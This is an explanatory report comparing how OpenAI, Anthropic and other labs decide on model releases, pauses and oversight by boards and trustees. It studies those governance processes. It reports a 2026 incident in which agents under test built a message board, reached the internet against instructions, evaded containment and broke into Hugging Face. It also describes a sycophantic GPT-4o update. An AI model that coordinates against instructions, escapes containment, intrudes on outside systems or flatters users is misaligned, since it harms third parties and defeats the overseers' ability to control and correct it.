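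The SAG also cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. OpenAI calls this a "filibuster" and lets its leadership decide without the SAG. This prevents a divided or overworked group from accidentally blocking a launch. But if the SAG wants another week to run a test, it has to persuade the person who is about to launch the model. The board can reverse that person's decision, but the SAG cannot force it to.

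OpenAI keeps the reports sent to its Safety Advisory Group. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI also publishes what it tested and why it decided to go ahead.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. This record may be the most useful one, because staff who later see one of those conditions arise would know to reopen the decision. The document also covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It has no separate process for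 deciding on releases and refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that makes the chief executive the final judge.

OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August 2026, the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation of training runs. The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* appears to be still in force, since OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated it.

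### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The main document in Anthropic's procedure is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), each report covers all the models the company offers to the public. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones because they might act against their developers' intentions or automate research.

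Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the report and the feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. After approving it, they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the board.

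Sending the feedback along with the report is a good rule. In the hypothetical release, nobody above the manager could see that one tester disagreed. At Anthropic, the criticism should reach both the people who decide and the people who oversee them. The policy doesn't specify whether they get the original comments or a summary, which could matter a lot if only one person is critical.

The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The report needs approval from both, so presumably either can block it. A second veto helps most when the two people judge independently, but the RSO works for the chief executive and so may not be very independent.

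The RSO also oversees how the company carries out the policy, interprets it in doubtful cases, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports of possible violations. An RSO who approves a release under the policy might later have to consider a complaint that the release violated it, although staff can also take such complaints to someone else.

Because Risk Reports are published on a schedule, Anthropic can release a model between two of them. If the new model is significantly more capable than the models covered by its published risk analyses, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The policy makes the RSO responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, but it doesn't expressly require this analysis to go through the full process of drafting, criticism and joint approval, so a single launch may get a less thorough review than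 the periodic report.

Anthropic also reviews some of its past decisions. If it started using a risky model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. It must also disclose notable departures from the safeguards it had described. Few release procedures include this kind of review, which is probably the only way for a company to find out whether it tends to approve models too readily.

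The two companies also apply different tests, with OpenAI asking whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and Anthropic asking whether the benefits justify the risks that remain. Anthropic's test states the trade-off more openly, since no safeguard is perfect and a company releases a model because it expects some benefit. But it could allow a high risk if the expected benefits were large enough, and the people estimating those benefits work for the company that sells the model. OpenAI's test avoids that problem, but its executives must decide what "sufficiently" means.

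### When a competitor's model is part of the argument

Both companies allow themselves to consider marginal risk. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever competitors did, but it no longer makes that promise unconditionally.

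Suppose a competitor already sells a model that helps novices make biological weapons, with hardly any safeguards. Anthropic might then argue that its own, better-protected model adds little to the danger. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO. When the overall risk from the industry's models is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

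The extra approvals add more protection when people judge the report more independently. With the reviewers' error rates from the earlier example, going from two approvers to four would cut the share of unsafe models that pass from 4% to 0.16% if all four judged independently. If they shared one judgement half the time, the share would fall only from 12% to about 10%. The second calculation is probably closer to the truth, because the board and the trust would both be reading a report by the company's own staff. They would judge better if they also had evidence from another source.

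Another weakness is that Anthropic doesn't specify who decides when marginal risk plays a "major role". Since the report goes first to the chief executive and the RSO, they may well decide whether the rule that limits their own authority applies. The board and the trust could object when they receive the report, but by then the two executives would already have approved it.

Besides meeting the conditions described earlier, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the competitor's release before lowering its own safeguards, and must share information showing that they are still stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic sets no such minimum for these cases. But OpenAI doesn't require anyone beyond its usual decision-makers to approve the change.

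Competitors' models can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. The SAG considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't attach the same conditions to that judgement. A competitor's careless release could therefore make the SAG more willing to recommend a launch without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements. A company could combine the two approaches, with a minimum level of protection like OpenAI's and outside approval like Anthropic's.

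### How twelve companies' rules compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it described the practice to the highest standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the other three areas, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

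Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, so most of what these companies lack in governance is already in some competitor's policy.

| What the researchers looked for | Highest score | Companies scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|
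| A defined procedure for go/no-go decisions | 75% (six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic) | None |
| An executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | 50% (Microsoft) | 7 |
| A management committee dedicated to risk | 90% (G42) | At least 9 |

Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for their go/no-go procedures. Companies are evidently much more willing to describe how they decide than to appoint someone independent to check the decision. A procedure can score well without being strict. OpenAI got 75% for one in which the chief executive can ignore the advisory group. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether companies had made a commitment and did not assess how good it was.

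They also scored only what companies had written in their policies. A company with careful but unpublished practices would therefore score badly, and one that broke its promises could still score well. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. One of the researchers had led the earlier paper that supplied the criteria, and their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

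The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's RSO was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Banks and other high-risk businesses usually separate these jobs, because people are poor judges of their own decisions. The study scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025. A later revision notes that Anthropic has replaced that policy, but doesn't score the new one. Under the current policy, the RSO clearly both takes part in decisions and oversees compliance, so the two jobs are still not separate.

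#### Who decides at the other companies

Google DeepMind bases its reviews on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. Under the September 2025 version, if a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company makes it generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. That version also extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

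The February 2025 version gave examples of bodies that could approve the response when a model came close to a critical level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which would act in a given case, or whether one could overrule another. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind their highest score for explaining how its thresholds relate to its safeguards, but only 12% for governance. Outsiders can learn much more about the argument the company has to make for a release than about the people who have to be convinced by it.

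Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates, who receive the capability assessments with a recommendation. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards. Both companies scored 75% for their go/no-go procedures.

xAI scored 10%. Its policy allows it to shut a system down temporarily if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", but it doesn't have to. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

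G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has the clearest arrangement on paper. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them is in charge of building or selling the models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, each company's chief executive is responsible for both the product and the decision to release it.

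Companies have some reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it published, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. A company that says who decides and sets a firm condition is easier to catch breaking its rules than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Unless the law sets a minimum for what frameworks must contain, the fines could discourage companies from including the details that make a framework enforceable.

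### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. About a week later, OpenAI published an unusually frank review, which shows how the company weighed conflicting evidence before an ordinary launch. The episode wasn't a test of the SAG, because sycophancy isn't one of the areas that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks.

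The automated evaluations had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try out each model by hand, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured it.

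The company launched the model because the numbers were favourable, even though its testers had an unease they couldn't quantify. In its review, the company called this the wrong decision. It wrote that "we" had made the decision, without naming the person or group responsible.

As part of the update, OpenAI had begun to reward the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes this weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also largely measured whether users liked the answers. People often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model was likely to do well on the test, and the good results were less reassuring than they looked. Only the expert testers had a different kind of evidence, and the company gave it too little weight.

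By Sunday 27 April, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It could withdraw the new version from every user because it had never published the model's weights.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, give hands-on testing more weight, and add tests for sycophancy. Under the new rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. But testers probably have vague misgivings about many models that turn out to be fine, so someone still has to judge which misgivings justify a delay.

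### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The people who decide on a release also depend on the specialists who prepare the evidence. At OpenAI, the preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

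OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The Next Web added the denial to its article a day after publication and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

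Constantin and OpenAI agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Whether they are called a team matters less for release decisions than whether someone still combines their findings. Constantin argues that no single team now has a full view of the risks, while by OpenAI's account Jain is in a position to have one.

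Someone needs to put the specialists' findings together, because the risks affect one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model that has strong hacking skills and can work alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring and isolation, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A biologist who relies on that monitoring to judge a model safe would need to know what the cybersecurity specialists had found. Stasser and Titus's students rarely managed to combine scattered facts like these. The SAG could do it for OpenAI, provided that the reports it receives describe the connections.

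## When boards and trustees can overrule management

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer works for Anthropic's chief executive. If a chief executive wants to release a model, only someone above them can overrule the decision. That can be the company's directors, a committee of the board, or trustees who choose the directors.

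To overrule management, boards and trustees need legal power, which lawyers can write into a charter or a contract. They also need information, because they can't stop a launch they haven't heard about, and time to act before management's decision takes effect. They need staff, or some other way to check what management tells them. Finally, they have to withstand pressure from employees and investors to back down.

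### Two disputes over OpenAI's earlier safety board

OpenAI used to review models through a Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel separate from its board of directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* mentions a safety committee that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, a major investor, which appears to be the same panel. Most of the sworn evidence about the DSB comes from Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and others of betraying its charitable mission.

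Press accounts often merge two disputes about the DSB, one over a test in India and one over a model called GPT-4 Turbo. In India, Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described this in court, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to have reliable safety processes before the technology became more powerful. The directors complained that Altman hadn't told them Microsoft had run the test without approval.

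The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo took place inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had said the model didn't need a DSB review. She checked with Jason Kwon, the head of that department, and found his account didn't match Altman's. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports this testimony and takes the model's name from The New Yorker. According to AI Directory, Murati then put the model through the DSB anyway. If so, the review happened, and her complaint is that Altman gave her a false reason to skip it.

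Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, made the same allegation in a memo to three other directors. In a deposition in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said the screenshots in that part of the memo all came from Murati. He had never asked Kwon about it and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. The memo therefore repeated Murati's evidence without adding to it, though directors who heard from both of them could easily have mistaken it for corroboration.

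After that, the accounts differ more. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman misreported the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. Either she or the reporter seems to have conflated the two disputes. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review, which conflicts with the report that Murati sent the model to the DSB. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo put this claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side. Schizer, assuming that Molo could prove it, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

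*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* includes a third complaint, about what Altman told the directors. In winter 2022, he told them that the joint committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

Altman defended his honesty in general terms, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Some testimony from Musk's witnesses helped Altman's side. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", in testimony that TechYes reproduces. Campbell conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

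According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors.

### November 2023

At the time, a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit company. Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, sat on it with three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and no investor could outvote it.

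OpenAI's board had strong legal power but much weaker information about the company. Toner later said that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). McCauley testified that they had little confidence in what management told them, which was their main means of oversight. They got much of their evidence privately from two executives, Sutskever and Murati. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, mostly from Murati's screenshots. He sent it to them by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

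On 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive. They also removed him and Brockman from the board. In public, they said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. But he testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He hadn't checked several of the memo's claims with the people they concerned.

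More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati was briefly interim chief executive before Emmett Shear replaced her. Later that week the board agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Sutskever had recommended Altman's dismissal but by then supported his return.

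The 750 people who signed the letter hadn't seen the memo, and at least some had reasons other than confidence in Altman. Campbell signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, backed his return because she thought the company might fall apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. McCauley pointed out that many employees had money at stake, because the dismissal coincided with a tender offer in which they could sell shares to investors.

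The letter probably worked a bit like a bank run. Even employees who trusted the directors had good reason to sign once most of their colleagues had, because little of the company would be left to protect if the staff quit. Microsoft made the employees' threat to quit credible by offering them jobs.

In a meeting that week, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these weren't extreme circumstances of that kind. If directors with a safety veto will never accept the company's collapse, anyone who can credibly threaten to cause it can overrule them. But if they accept it too readily, they may destroy a fairly careful developer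 and send its researchers to a less careful one.

OpenAI's managers said at the time that the dismissal wasn't about safety. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed a breakdown in communication, and Shear said the board had not acted over any specific safety disagreement. So the events of November 2023 don't show what would have happened if the board had only delayed a model. But dismissal is a board's strongest sanction against a chief executive who ignores such a delay, and OpenAI's board couldn't enforce the dismissal.

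### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024, at first to make recommendations. After a 90-day review, it became an independent oversight committee of the board that September, and Altman left it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: the chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". This wording left some doubt about whether the committee could act alone.

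The attorneys general of California and Delaware removed most of that doubt in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. It had to negotiate with the two attorneys general because they supervise charities in their states. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors and can remove them.

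Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation, not the corporation. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The SSC is therefore a separate stage of approval, unlike the Safety Advisory Group.

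The agreements also let Kolter, who can't sit on the corporation's board, attend all its meetings and receive all the information its directors receive. The corporation must give the Foundation the employees, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need his consent.

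The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that directors of OpenAI's for-profit corporation may consider only its mission when deciding safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests, so a director who votes for an expensive delay on safety grounds can cite this rule if investors object.

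The duty is less strict than it looks, because a director can describe commercial success as serving the mission. For example, a director who accepts Altman's argument that safe AI requires enormous investment could vote for a launch because of the future revenue and believe in good faith that they had considered only the mission. An outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

#### Two formal requests for delay

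In November 2025, Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its work (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). But on 12 May 2026 he testified in Musk v. Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that he had met no pushback.

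Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that anyone above OpenAI's management has held up a release. It weakens an objection that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen raised when OpenAI restructured. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit had tried to do so in 2023 but failed.

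If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) asks for more data, the launch apparently waits, which suggests that the committee can get the time it needs. A launch doesn't have to wait for the Safety Advisory Group.

But Kolter didn't identify the models, the lengths of the delays or the reasons for them. Two requests could show that the committee is vigilant or lenient, depending on how many dangerous launches it reviewed. Management complied each time, so it is unclear what would happen if it refused. A short delay is far less disruptive than a dismissal, so staff and investors have much less reason to fight it. A six-month halt just before a stock market listing would be a proper test of the committee's power.

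#### The critics' case and a new director

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two AI policy groups, assessed whether OpenAI was keeping its promises as of September. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, largely because of Kolter's testimony, but "potentially noncompliant" on the duty to consider only the mission and on resources for the Foundation.

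The report's main structural criticism is that the same people sit on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the corporation. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. The two directors OpenAI had added in July joined both boards, and they too ran companies that buy from OpenAI.

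The overlap between the two boards gives the Foundation's directors plenty of information about the business. It also means that when the Foundation appoints or removes the corporation's directors, nearly all the people deciding are judging themselves and their colleagues. The agreements require annual training on the directors' separate duties, but this seems unlikely to make much difference.

The lawyers also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help oversee the corporation. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so his remarks may sound worse than he meant.

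OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have undisclosed staff support, and it has regular contact with the company's safety teams, though those teams report to the managers whose decisions the SSC reviews. Part-time directors without their own analysts can ask good questions about a test report, but they can hardly repeat the test. The OpenAI Foundation's board has the final say on what support it reasonably needs, so if the SSC lacks staff, the directors have apparently either not asked for them or not insisted.

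The Hugging Face break-in shows why this matters. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation by 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were behind the break-in. The lawyers could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the models, but OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

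A committee that meets to review major releases may not learn of a danger in internal testing until after it has caused harm. The SSC's approval right might cover such tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. Unless certain incidents must go straight to the SSC, the committee depends on managers to recognise when an incident is serious, which they failed to do at OpenAI that summer.

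Also in September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will observe the corporation's board meetings without a vote. In his government job, he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

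Christiano is the second Foundation director who isn't on the corporation's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second by late October 2026. This clearly satisfies Delaware's wording. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Not For Private Gain interprets it more broadly.

Christiano can also question technical claims that a lawyer or a general might have to take on trust, but one more expert director is not a substitute for a staff. If the four earlier members have stayed, three of the committee's five members still sit on both boards.

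#### The case for and against OpenAI's design

OpenAI's arrangement has several strengths. The committee can act on a single model without dismissing anyone, and it has done so. State officials can take a dispute over the agreement to court, and OpenAI can't withdraw from the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who later signed the Not For Private Gain report, told O'Brien in 2025 that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be just words on paper.

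The Foundation's wealth is also a problem. When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, worth some $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion. A long halt could reduce its value by more than the Foundation will spend on charitable work in years. The directors are supposed to ignore shareholders' interests in a safety decision, but a major shareholder is the charity they serve, and they could sincerely believe that its grants further the mission.

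McCauley, drawing on her time on OpenAI's board, testified that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" when the public good was at stake. She also testified that the failures of the company's internal governance were a reason for stronger government regulation.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gives outsiders the power to choose directors, but mostly leaves decisions about particular models to those directors and to management. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove directors. The number of seats they fill has risen over time to the present majority. The trustees also choose their own successors.

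The trust mostly advises on safety decisions, including changes to the safety policy. Its approval is required only for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Its right to request outside reviews could partly make up for a lack of technical staff.

Trustees who objected to an ordinary release would have to persuade the directors or replace them. They might not have time, because they see a Risk Report only after management has approved it, and a company can launch a model much faster than trustees can find new directors. Even new directors wouldn't have to follow the trustees' instructions. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they would ordinarily have to balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's directors aren't allowed to do this on safety matters.

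Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public showed that its seven co-founders hold most of the remaining power. A company they own holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

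The trust's power has no end date, but the trust can be amended. In the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' shares count towards the supermajority, none can form without them. They couldn't reach one alone, but with a threshold of two thirds, for example, they would need only a third of the other votes.

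There is a reasonable case for this design. Trustees cannot directly hold Anthropic's stock, so they have less to lose from a delay than OpenAI's Foundation. Public investors can't remove a cautious board or, as long as the founders favour caution, force a change of policy. The trustees also receive criticism from inside the company, which OpenAI's directors had to collect in secret in 2023.

The case against this arrangement is that the founders both control the vote and run the company. They include its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose decisions the trust exists to check. Investors could do little to stop the founders and trustees if the two groups agreed. If they disagreed, the trustees could have their directors dismiss Amodei, but they would then face popular founders, employees with valuable shares, and competitors eager to hire those employees. The founders would also still control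 most other shareholder votes. Sam Altman regained his job at OpenAI in 2023 without that advantage.

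## How work is stopped and resumed, and how safety rules are changed

Most decisions to stop dangerous work never reach a board. An engineer halts a run or a security team shuts down a test, and later somebody lets the work continue. The powers to stop work, resume it and change the safety rules are separate, and a company can guard one carefully while neglecting the others. Halting a run achieves little if a manager can restart it the next morning on the same evidence. A strict rule about restarting also achieves little if executives can change it the same week.

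### The decision to continue in July 2026

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team noticed in late May that an agent, a model that works through a task on its own, was leaving messages for other agents and had reached the internet, though it shouldn't have been able to do either. The leaders who handled the next incident didn't know that the agents had built a message board.

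On 27 June, responders advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal server. Security staff blocked the weakness they knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, according to Not For Private Gain, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI could easily have waited at the start of July, because it only had to leave the tests switched off. But the staff in charge thought the problem was a security hole in a server, and once they had fixed it they had no obvious reason to keep waiting. The team that had seen the messages in May knew that the agents had learned to cooperate against instructions. That would have changed the decision the staff thought they were making, because such agents may well look for another way to cooperate after a repair, and these found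 one within about a day. The relevant information was split between the two groups, much like in the hidden profiles that Stasser and Titus gave their students.

OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. That is easier to see afterwards, since a company that tests models constantly must see plenty of odd behaviour that comes to nothing. But pausing cybersecurity tests would have been much less disruptive than the two-week training pause that followed the break-in. If two weeks without the tests would have been a twentieth as disruptive, pausing them would have been worthwhile for even a 5% chance of preventing the break-in, without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

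OpenAI also hadn't been running its automated monitors on these tests because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the responders in June had noticed suspicious activity and still advised against stopping, so an alert might not have changed their minds without something like the later 30-minute rule.

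### Astra, from pause to release

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert. It then halted frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case what could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered some of the training for Astra, which was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI soon had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. The table shows which of the company's decisions that summer followed from the *Preparedness Framework*.

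| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Did the existing policy provide for it? |
|---|---|---|
| After 19 July | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | No. The policy's thresholds concern capabilities, and this pause followed an incident |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | Partly. The policy called for a halt at Critical, but OpenAI devised the controls at the time |
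| 18 August | Announced new requirements for isolation, monitoring and evidence of alignment | No |
| 28 August | Restarted its large frontier training run | No. The conditions for restarting were new |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release | Yes for the threshold and the test of sufficiency, no for the particular safeguards |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on its advanced cybersecurity abilities | Yes, under the ordinary release procedure |

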